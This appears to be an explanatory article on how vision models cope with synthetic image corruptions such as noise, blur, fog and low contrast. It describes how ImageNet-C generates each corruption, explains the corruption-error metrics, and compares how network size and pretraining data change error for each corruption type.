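# Image corruptions that stay hard for large vision models: noise, blur, contrast and fog

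## Image corruptions and the models tested on them

An image corruption is a change to a photograph's appearance, such as noise, blur, fog or a loss of contrast, that leaves its correct label unchanged. Image recognition models make more errors on corrupted photographs than on clean ones. Larger models, and models trained on more images, make fewer of these errors on average, but the improvement varies widely between kinds of corruption.

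Most image corruptions have ordinary causes. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists several: camera sensors produce noise in low light, moving objects or poor focus blur the picture, rain and snow degrade it, and editing or compression can damage it afterwards.

### Image classifiers and ImageNet

An image classifier scores every label on a fixed list for each image it is given. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct label scores highest, and its top-1 error is the remaining share. Older results often use top-5 error, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines as the share of images whose correct label is not among the five highest-scoring labels.

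The standard test comes from the ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010. Its photographs come from Flickr and image search engines, and each has one of 1,000 labels. The 2012 version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Some labels are similar to each other, including 120 dog breeds, so the correct answer can depend on small details of the picture.

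The winning top-5 error on clean photographs fell from 16.4% in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won, to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A trained human's top-5 error is about 5%. The organisers then retired the classification contest.

### The design of ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set for measuring how much of this progress carried over to corrupted images. It applies 15 types of synthetic corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each image and 3.75 million in total. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital.

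The quantity of interest is the probability that a classifier $f$ still gives the right label $y$ after a corruption $c$ has altered the image $x$, averaged over the set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

ImageNet-C tests the average case, using the same corrupted images for every model. Research on adversarial examples instead looks for the worst small change an attacker could make against one particular model.

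Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train a model on the same corruptions they will test it on, since that would make the model look more robust than it is. They supply four extra types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

The table's settings are for ImageNet-sized images and come from yamle, a software library that includes an adapted copy of the released code. The real faults are mostly those that Hendrycks and Dietterich name; *VITA* (2022), a paper on data augmentation, adds converter errors as a cause of impulse noise.

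| Corruption type | Setting at severities 1 to 5 | Real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation: 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | sensor noise in low light |
| Shot noise | light level: 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 | light arriving as separate photons |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced: 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 | bit errors, converter errors |
| Defocus blur | disc radius in pixels: 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | camera out of focus |
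| Glass blur | blur width: 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.5; shuffle distance in pixels: 1, 2, 2, 3, 4; passes: 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 | frosted glass |
| Motion blur | streak radius: 10, 15, 15, 15, 20; spread: 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 | fast-moving camera |
| Zoom blur | largest enlargement: about 10, 15, 20, 24, 30% | camera moving quickly towards the object |
| Snow | weight of the original image: 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.55 | falling snow |
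| Frost | weight of the image: 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.6; weight of the ice: 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 | ice on a lens or window |
| Fog | strength: 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3; decay: 2, 2, 1.7, 1.5, 1.4 | fog |
| Brightness | amount added: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | changing daylight |
| Contrast | factor: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | lighting, colour of the object |
| Elastic transformation | displacement strength as a multiple of image width: 2, 2, 0.05, 0.07, 0.12 | stretched or squeezed regions |
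| Pixelation | size of the reduced copy: 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 | enlarging a low-resolution image |
| JPEG compression | quality: 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | lossy file compression |

### How the code generates each corruption

In the rules below, $x$ is the value of one colour channel at one pixel, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The code clips results to this range.

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value, giving $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. At severity 5, $\sigma$ is 0.38, more than a third of the brightness range.

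Shot noise imitates the counting of photons. The code draws a count from a Poisson distribution with mean $cx$ and divides it by $c$, so a smaller $c$ means less light and a noisier picture. Before the cut-off, the standard deviation of the result is $\sqrt{x/c}$. For a mid-grey value of 0.5, it is 0.09 at severity 1 and 0.41 at severity 5, close to the Gaussian settings. Unlike Gaussian noise, shot noise shrinks as $x$ falls and leaves pure black unchanged.

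Impulse noise replaces a randomly chosen share of the values with 0 or 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the code treats the three colour channels separately, the specks are coloured, and replacing 27% of values leaves about 61% of pixels with at least one wrong channel ($1 - 0.73^3$).

Blurs remove detail from the photograph. Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average over a disc around it. A disc of radius 3 covers about 30 pixels, and one of radius 10 covers more than 300. Glass blur applies a mild Gaussian blur (a weighted average of neighbouring pixels), swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen one a few pixels away, repeats the swaps for a set number of passes, and then blurs again, which leaves edges ragged as well as soft. Zoom blur averages the photograph with a series of slightly enlarged copies of itself, so the centre stays fairly sharp while the margins smear outwards.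 Motion blur averages pixels along a line at a random angle.

Contrast has the simplest rule of all. If $\mu$ is the mean of a colour channel over the whole image, then

$$x' = \mu + k(x - \mu)$$

Lowering contrast amounts to blending the photograph with a flat image of its own average colour, as *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* (2023) describes it. Every difference in the picture is multiplied by the same factor $k$, whether it belongs to a broad shadow or a single hair. A model could mostly undo this by stretching the values again, but image files store brightness in 256 whole-number levels, so rounding permanently destroys the faintest differences. At $k = 0.05$, even a picture that used the full range has only about 13 levels left.

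Fog combines a loss of contrast with an added pattern. The pattern $m$ comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which fills in a grid by repeated halving: each new point gets the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and the offsets shrink as the grid becomes finer. The outcome is a cloud with large smooth patches and some finer texture. With $a$ as the strength and $M$ as the brightest value in the photograph, the rule is

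$$x' = (x + a\,m)\,\frac{M}{M + a}$$

For a photograph that reaches full brightness ($M = 1$), the last factor is 0.4 at severity 1 and 0.25 at severity 5. At severity 1, fog therefore reduces the contrast of the original picture exactly as much as the contrast corruption does, and also adds a cloud. At severity 5, fog reduces it much less than the contrast corruption does (a factor of 0.25 against 0.05), but the cloud can take up three quarters of the brightness range. The decay setting also falls from 2 at severity 1 to 1.4 at severity 5, so the offsets shrink more slowly and the fog has more fine texture.

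The snow corruption whitens the picture and adds a layer of random flakes, blurred in the direction they fall. Frost is a weighted sum of the photograph and a random crop from a picture of ice. The brightness corruption adds a constant to every pixel's brightness without changing its hue. Elastic transformation shifts pixels along a smoothed random field, pixelation shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, and JPEG compression saves the picture at very low quality.

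Each corruption type has its own severity scale, so level 3 fog and level 3 defocus blur are not designed to be equally hard. The highest level can also be too severe to be a useful test. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering image models, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. An error on such an image may be weak evidence about the model.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports separate results for the stored files and for corruptions computed in memory, because the compression can noticeably change a model's accuracy.

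### CIFAR-10-C, the small version

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images with ten labels. It includes the four extra types, and rbalestr-lab's *CIFAR-10-C* documentation lists 950,000 images (19 types, five severities, 10,000 test images). Researchers like it because experiments on it take little compute, and they still use it. For example, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trains simple classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 and tests them on the corrupted version.

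Results on CIFAR-10-C cannot be assumed to hold on ImageNet-C, partly because its settings are milder. Its strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, and its strongest contrast corruption keeps 15% of the original contrast instead of 5%. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C paper, also reported that robustness on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

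### The models

Two architectures dominate image recognition. Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and the later ResNet family, pass small filters over the image and combine their outputs, layer by layer, into larger patterns. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. A 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 196 patches if each patch is 16 pixels wide. In a name such as ViT-L/14, "L" is the size class, "large", and 14 is the patch width in pixels. In the DINOv3 family, which *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* tabulates, "small" means 22 million parameters, "base" 86 million and "large" 307 million, and the biggest model has about 7 billion.

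Models with the same architecture can be trained in different ways. In classical supervised training, people label the images, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the labels. Image-text models instead learn from images and their captions. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the caption. Training makes the two lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched pairs. The trained model can then classify an image by comparing it with the names of the labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests both the ResNet and transformer versions of CLIP. SigLIP, a later image-text model from Google, uses a different training objective.

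Self-supervised models learn without labels or captions. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters to produce consistent outputs for different crops of the same image and to fill in hidden patches. They selected 1.689 billion images from about 17 billion public Instagram images, aiming for balanced coverage, and added other collections, including ImageNet. To test such a model on ImageNet, researchers usually freeze it and train only a linear classifier on its output.

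A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. It typically joins an image encoder, often from the CLIP or SigLIP families, to a large language model. The language model can't use any detail that the encoder loses. Encoders also differ in how they process images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts encoders that work at one fixed resolution with Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that can process an image in tiles at several scales.

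### Scale and pretraining data

Scale here means the number of parameters, the values that a model learns during training. Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before the model is adapted to the task under test. Models with the same number of parameters can be pretrained on different numbers and selections of images.

Making a network larger without changing its basic design can reduce its error on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNeXt-50 with the larger ResNeXt-101. Error on clean images fell from 22.9% to 21.0%, and average error on corrupted images, relative to AlexNet's, fell from 68.2% to 62.2%.

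Data can matter as much. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists average failure scores on ImageNet-C (lower is better) for many CLIP models. ViT-L/14 scores 28.9 after training on MetaCLIP, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, and 21.7 after training on DataComp-1B, which has over a billion. It scores 24.8 with OpenAI's own 400 million pairs, so the choice of pairs matters as well as the number. Siméoni and colleagues report a wider gap on their ImageNet-C measure (again lower is better), with DINOv3 at 19.6 and Web-DINO, another self-supervised model with 7 billion parameters, at 31.2. EVA-CLIP, an image-text model with 18 billion parameters, scores 33.0. These models differ in training method as well as data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it does show that parameter count alone is not a sufficient guide to robustness. Wang and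 colleagues tested a range of popular models and likewise concluded that robustness does not necessarily grow with model size or data size.

All of these figures are averages over corruption types, so an average of 20 could mean moderate trouble with every type or severe trouble with a few. The averages don't show which types still cause many errors in large, widely trained models. One possible reason some types remain harder is spatial frequency, meaning how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Noise adds fine grain, while fog mostly adds smooth shading, and a model may tolerate one much better than the other. Another possible reason is the training data. A collection of billions of web images probably already contains many foggy, blurred and badly compressed photographs, so a good score on those types may be due more to familiarity than to general robustness.

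## What counts as a corruption that stays hard

A corruption type can be hard for a model in at least four senses: the model still makes many errors on it, it makes many errors compared with an older network, its accuracy falls far below its accuracy on clean images, or larger models and more training data bring little improvement. These measures often rank the same corruption types differently, so a claim like "glass blur is harder than impulse noise" is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

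### Error, corruption error and relative corruption error

Remaining error is the simplest of the four. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The average over the five severities is

$$\bar{E}^f_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}$$

This number matters most to someone who has to use the model on such images, but it also depends on how much damage the designers of the test chose to do with each type. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by AlexNet's error on the same images. The result is the corruption error (CE):

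$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Researchers usually report corruption error (CE) as a percentage of AlexNet's error, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption type and lower is better. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the CEs for the 15 types.

Suppose a model has 30% error on both brightness and impulse noise. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise, so the two CEs are

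$$\frac{30}{56.5} = 53\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{30}{92.3} = 33\%$$

The model gets equally many images wrong in both cases, but brightness looks much harder by CE because CE measures error relative to AlexNet's, and AlexNet was already fairly good at brightness. Dividing by AlexNet's error also means that mCE gives more weight to errors on the corruption types AlexNet handled well. One extra percentage point of error adds 1.8 points to the brightness CE but only 1.1 to the impulse noise CE. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work, even one with 100% error, which would make CE equal to the plain error.

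CE also mixes robustness with general accuracy. A rise in clean accuracy lowers every CE if the drop caused by corruption stays the same. Suppose a better network has an error rate five percentage points lower on all images, clean and corrupted. Its error on both corruption types is now 25%, and its CEs fall to 44% and 27%, even though corruption reduces its accuracy by as much as before.

Relative corruption error (relative CE) subtracts the clean error first:

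$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%. If the model in the example started with a clean error of 20%, its relative CE is 10/13.0, or 77%, on brightness and 10/48.8, or 20%, on impulse noise. The five-point improvement changes neither value. A model that gets every image wrong, clean or corrupted, has a perfect relative CE of zero, so relative CE needs to be reported with clean accuracy.

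For a single model, the drop from clean accuracy ranks the corruption types in the same order as the remaining error, because the same clean error is subtracted from each. Only dividing by AlexNet's drop changes the order. The table shows the size of this change using Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with a clean error of 23.9%. ResNet-50's error on each type is approximate because it is calculated by multiplying its CE by AlexNet's error. All values are percentages.

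| Corruption type | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 77 | 83 | 107 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 73 | 89 | 126 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 73 | 82 | 107 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 80 | 104 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 68 | 78 | 101 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 64 | 80 | 110 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 62 | 75 | 97 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 61 | 75 | 97 |
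| Motion blur | 78.6 | 61 | 78 | 107 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 61 | 71 | 89 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 55 | 77 | 111 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 55 | 85 | 146 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 | 77 | 132 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 | 62 |

Impulse noise is the hardest type by error, glass blur by CE, and elastic transformation by relative CE. JPEG compression has the second-lowest error but the second-highest relative CE, because it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 23 points and AlexNet's by only 17. On all three measures, brightness is the easiest type and fog is among the easiest.

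ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7, a clear improvement on AlexNet, but its relative mCE (the average of the 15 relative CEs) is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress on corrupted images between the two networks came from better overall accuracy. Better overall accuracy doesn't explain every network's gains. DenseNet-121 has a clean error of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, but does better on both averages, with an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8.

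### Improvement with scale and data

The fourth sense of "hard" compares two models. A natural measure is the share of the smaller or less trained model's errors that the better one removes:

$$1 - \frac{\bar{E}^{\,\mathrm{better}}_c}{\bar{E}^{\,\mathrm{worse}}_c} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}^{\mathrm{better}}_c}{\mathrm{CE}^{\mathrm{worse}}_c}$$

AlexNet's error cancels, so published CEs are enough to calculate it, and the choice of baseline no longer matters.

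*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) gives corruption errors (CEs) for a large ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet and for the same network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images. Pretraining lowered the mean CE from 66.7 to 51.7. The contrast CE fell by 38% (from 66 to 41) and the fog CE by 30% (from 60 to 42), but the CEs for glass blur (from 79 to 72) and elastic transformation (from 74 to 67) fell by only about 9% each. That is proportionally less than the drop in error on clean images, which was 14% (from 20.7% to 17.8%).

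A proportional measure can also mislead, because it hides how many percentage points the error fell. Pretraining removed similar shares of the brightness errors (26%) and the impulse noise errors (28%), but error fell by about 7 percentage points for brightness and 18 for impulse noise. A type on which the model makes few errors can't improve by many points, however good the new training is. It therefore makes sense to say that a type "stays hard" only when its error is still high and also falls little with scale or data. Glass blur qualifies, with the network still getting about 59% of the glass-blurred images wrong after training on a billion extra images.

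### Severity levels are not matched

All of these rankings depend on the strengths that Hendrycks and Dietterich picked for each type. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the accuracy of Inception v3, a convolutional network, at every level of fog and contrast:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
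| Accuracy on fog (%) | 67.3 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| Accuracy on contrast (%) | 68.2 | 63.4 | 53.9 | 30.7 | 9.7 |

Contrast and fog are about equally hard at severities 1 and 2, but contrast is far harder at severity 5. The five-level averages are 60.0% and 45.2%, and nearly all of that difference comes from the last two contrast settings, which keep 10% and 5% of the original contrast. If the designers had stopped at 30%, these results would not have shown contrast to be much harder than fog.

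Severity levels also have no fixed physical meaning. Fauzan and Surya (2026) estimate in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* that all five ImageNet-C fog levels correspond to visibility of 55 to 110 metres. The small vision-language models they tested failed only in much thicker fog.

It is hard to find a measured image property that can be used to match the severity of different corruption types. *AegisBench* (2026) tests systems that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs. At the highest severity, its synthetic smoke and dust hazes leave almost the same overall contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet one detector found 39% of the people through the smoke and 6% through the dust. For each ImageNet-C corruption, *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) calculated how much Gaussian noise would change an image-quality score by the same amount.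 The quality measures it compared gave different results for geometric changes such as elastic transformation, so the equivalent amount of noise depended on the measure.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the five levels with a continuous scale. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original picture's visual information survives, and defined the damage as

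$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF})$$

A value of 0 means no visible loss and 1 means total loss. The robustness score is then the average accuracy over that whole range, with every amount of damage counting equally:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim U(0,1)}\left[P\left(f(x') = y \mid \Delta_v = v\right)\right]$$

Here $x'$ is the corrupted image and $y$ its correct label. The scale has the advantage of accounting for the photograph, which matters because the same increase in brightness can ruin a bright picture and improve a dark one. Shen and colleagues found that ImageNet-C covers only part of the range and so misses some failures. However, their method can't handle geometric changes. The haze result also suggests that two types of corruption can match on one statistic and still differ greatly in difficulty.

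Comparing two models on the same corruption type is safer, since both are tested on the same images. But the comparison won't show any improvement if the corruption is so mild that both models get nearly everything right, or so strong that both fail.

### JPEG re-saving

The light JPEG compression of the released ImageNet-C files can change results greatly. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on images with added Gaussian noise and tested it on Gaussian noise at severity 5. It was 57% accurate when they generated the noise in memory and 10% accurate on the released files. In one example, the network classified a noisy image of a space shuttle correctly with 99% confidence, but classified the compressed copy, which looks almost identical to a person, as a submarine with 52% confidence.

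The way the files were saved has a smaller effect on the ordinary Inception v3, but it still changes how the corruption types rank by difficulty. When the images were corrupted in memory, the model's average accuracy was 40.3% on both Gaussian noise and defocus blur. On the released files, it was 36.6% on the noise and 31.1% on the blur. Even on fog at severity 1, accuracy fell by six points.

Compression can also hide the benefit of a training method. Training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise, averaged over severities, by 27 points when the noise was added in memory (from 40.3% to 67.5%), but by less than 4 points on the released compressed files (from 36.6% to 40.3%), possibly because the network had learned to expect uncompressed noise. Results on one version can't be compared directly with results on the other.

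### Images that have lost the information

If a corruption destroys the detail that separates two breeds of dog, no model can reliably tell them apart. An estimate of the best possible accuracy would show how much of the error is avoidable. Two practical ways to get this estimate are to ask people to classify the corrupted images or to train a model on the corruption.

Shen and colleagues compared models with people on a large scale. They showed images to 7,718 online participants for 200 milliseconds each, asked them to choose among 16 broad categories, and collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images. No model matched people in both accuracy and consistency across the whole range of corruption, although a few did slightly better at some levels. People handled the different kinds of noise about equally well, but the networks did not. This suggests that some kinds of noise are harder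 for the networks largely because of the networks themselves, not because those kinds hide more of the image.

Human accuracy is still an imperfect ceiling. People can score below a model, especially when they see a picture for only a fifth of a second. *LAION-C* (2025), a later benchmark, gave its 19 participants 2.5 seconds. Choosing among 16 categories is also easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. Noise that hides a dog's breed may leave it obviously a dog, so a good human score on the easier task doesn't prove that the image still contains enough detail for the harder one.

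Training a network on the corruption makes its benchmark score unfair, but it helps show what accuracy is possible on the full task. Ford and colleagues' ordinary Inception v3 had 75.9% accuracy on clean images and 40.3% on Gaussian noise generated in memory, a loss of 35.6 points. The network trained on noise reached 67.5%. At least 27 of the 35.6 points, about three quarters, were therefore avoidable, and lost information can explain at most the remaining 8.

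The true limit is probably higher still, because a network can fail to learn everything its training images would allow. Ford and colleagues trained a network on the small CIFAR-10 images with added noise of standard deviation 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. Part of that gap is overfitting, meaning the network had learned its training images too specifically.

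The best achievable accuracy has to be measured separately for each of the other corruption types. At the strongest contrast setting, where the ordinary Inception v3 was 9.7% accurate, rounding has destroyed some of the picture. Finding out how much of the 90% error comes from the model would require testing people or a network trained on low-contrast images.

### Synthetic blur and real blur

These corruptions are all artificial, so a model that handles ImageNet-C blur may not handle a photograph blurred by camera shake or poor focus.

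Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They found the photographs on Flickr by searching for an object's name together with the word "blurry". They then compared ten networks on these photographs and on the four ImageNet-C blurs. The table shows six of the ten networks. AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training images in varied ways, without using the ImageNet-C corruptions.

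| Network | Error on synthetic blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 58 | 54.3 |

The networks rank similarly on both tests, and every change that helped with synthetic blur also helped with real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as support for ImageNet-C. But the gains were smaller on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix removed 20 points of error on synthetic blur and only 7 on real blur. A larger share of the improvement carried over for the larger network (7 points and 4.4) and for extra pretraining data (6 and 3.9). The real-blur test has only 1,000 photographs, so each error rate on it has a standard error of about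 1.6 points, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Results from street scenes support the same conclusion. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a road photograph. Their average performance on synthetic corruptions correlated very strongly with their performance on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in bad conditions. This supports using synthetic tests to choose between models, but it doesn't establish that synthetic fog is as hard as real fog, or that the corruption types would rank in the same order in real conditions.

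Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari introduce a tougher test, VizWiz-Classification, in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*. It has 8,900 photographs that blind people took with their phones to find out what was in front of them. The photographs cover 200 ImageNet categories, and crowdworkers had flagged flaws such as blur or poor lighting in most of them. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 ImageNet models on the dataset and counted an answer as correct if it matched any object in the picture.

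On average the models were 10.3 points less accurate on flawed photographs than on clean ones from the same set. The gap was 5.3 points for dark photographs, 6.0 for blurred, 7.5 for badly framed, 11.1 for overexposed, 14.6 for rotated and 17.5 for obscured ones. ImageNet-C has no equivalent of the two worst flaws.

For 90 of the models, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari also compared accuracy on ImageNet-C with accuracy on the matching real photographs and fitted straight lines to the results. The slope was 0.42 for blur, 0.69 for brightness and 0.56 for all corruptions together. A model that is 10 points better on synthetic blur therefore tends to be only about 4 points better on really blurred photographs. Models trained with more data were on average 4.6 points above the overall line, but models with robustness training were not above it. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that researchers have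 fitted those training methods too closely to synthetic corruptions.

Blur explains only part of the low slopes. The models scored about 32 points lower on the clean VizWiz photographs than on ImageNet, so unfamiliar scenes and awkward viewpoints account for much of the difficulty. The flaw gaps also compare different photographs, not the same photograph with and without a flaw. Still, overexposed photographs had a larger gap than blurred ones, while ImageNet-C's brightness corruption was the easiest of the 15 types for ResNet-50. The overexposure result is based on only 320 photographs, compared with 2,528 for blur.

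## Error by corruption type as classifiers grow and see more data

The clearest way to separate the effects of size and training data is to compare networks that differ in only one of them. The Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101 has 88 million parameters, as does the version trained on ImageNet alone, so these two differ only in training data. Facebook also released wider versions, in which each layer computes more features, and the widest has 829 million parameters. These differ from the 88-million-parameter Instagram model only in size, because all of them were pretrained on the same noisily labeled images and then trained further on ImageNet.

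### A billion more images and a wider network

Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested the whole family on ImageNet-C and also used ImageNet-P, a companion test by Hendrycks and Dietterich that changes each picture gradually over a sequence of more than 30 frames. The flip rate in the table is how often a network changes its answer during a sequence, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate.

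| Training data | Width setting | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 8 | 79.3 | 66.6 | 91.1 | 46.1 |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 8 | 82.2 | 51.7 | 65.6 | 38.8 |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 16 | 84.2 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 32.7 |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 32 | 85.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 29.7 |
| Instagram, then ImageNet | 48 | 85.4 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 27.8 |

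The Instagram images lowered the mCE by 14.9 points. Widening the network to more than nine times as many parameters lowered it by another 6.0. The gap between the two effects is larger on relative mCE, which subtracts the errors a network already makes on clean images. The Instagram images lowered that score by 25.5 points, and widening the network lowered it by 3.8.

The images reduced clean error by 14% and mCE by 22%, so robustness improved more than general accuracy did. Widening the network reduced clean error by 18% but mCE by only 12%, so it mostly improved general accuracy.

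The result is different for the flip rate, which fell by 16% with the images and by 28% with the extra width. Larger networks in this family give noticeably steadier answers when a picture changes a little, but they don't necessarily give the right answer when the picture is badly damaged.

Switching to Instagram changed the number of images, their content and the quality of their labels. The comparison therefore shows the effect of this particular collection on the network, and another billion images might have had a different effect.

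### Gains for each corruption type

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) reports errors on all 15 corruption types for the two 88-million-parameter networks. It also includes a comparison that changes only the network, between ResNet-50 (25.5 million parameters) and the deeper ResNet-152 (60 million), both trained only on ImageNet. Another comparison changes only the training data, by pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times the size of ImageNet.

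The table shows the share of errors that each change removed, and the error rate of the ResNeXt-101 before and after Instagram pretraining. The error rates are averages over the five severities, calculated from the CEs as for ResNet-50. The last column shows how much lower the Instagram-pretrained network's accuracy is on corrupted images than on clean ones.

| Corruption type | Removed by deeper network (%) | Removed by ImageNet-21K (%) | Removed by Instagram (%) | Error, ImageNet only (%) | Error, with Instagram (%) | Remaining gap to clean accuracy (points) |
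|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9 | 6 | 9 | 65 | 59 | 42 |
| Zoom blur | 8 | 8 | 11 | 57 | 50 | 32 |
| Impulse noise | 8 | 24 | 28 | 66 | 47 | 29 |
| Snow | 9 | 12 | 23 | 60 | 46 | 28 |
| Shot noise | 11 | 22 | 28 | 62 | 45 | 27 |
| Gaussian noise | 9 | 24 | 28 | 60 | 43 | 26 |
| Defocus blur | 11 | 8 | 18 | 53 | 43 | 26 |
| Elastic transformation | 11 | 5 | 9 | 48 | 43 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 15 | 13 | 17 | 52 | 43 | 25 |
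| Frost | 9 | 5 | 23 | 55 | 42 | 24 |
| Contrast | 6 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 35 | 17 |
| Fog | 6 | 8 | 30 | 49 | 34 | 17 |
| JPEG compression | 16 | 18 | 20 | 39 | 31 | 13 |
| Pixelation | 10 | 30 | 34 | 44 | 29 | 11 |
| Brightness | 11 | 7 | 26 | 28 | 21 | 3 |
| Clean images | 9 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 18 | 0 |

Basart rounds the CEs to whole numbers, so differences of a point or two mean little. The calculation otherwise seems sound, because relative CEs calculated from the same figures average 65.5 for the Instagram network, close to the 65.6 that Orhan reports.

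Greater depth reduced errors fairly evenly across corruption types. ResNet-152 removed 6% to 16% of the errors on each type, compared with 9% on clean images, and contrast and fog improved least. In a separate set of training runs, Basart found that the mean corruption error (mCE) kept falling with depth, from 80.6 with 50 layers to 74.0 with 152 and 68.5 with 500.

The gains from extra data varied much more by corruption type. The Instagram images reduced error most on contrast, pixelation and the three kinds of noise, and least on zoom blur, glass blur and elastic transformation. ImageNet-21K also helped most with pixelation, contrast and noise, and helped little with those two blurs and elastic transformation.

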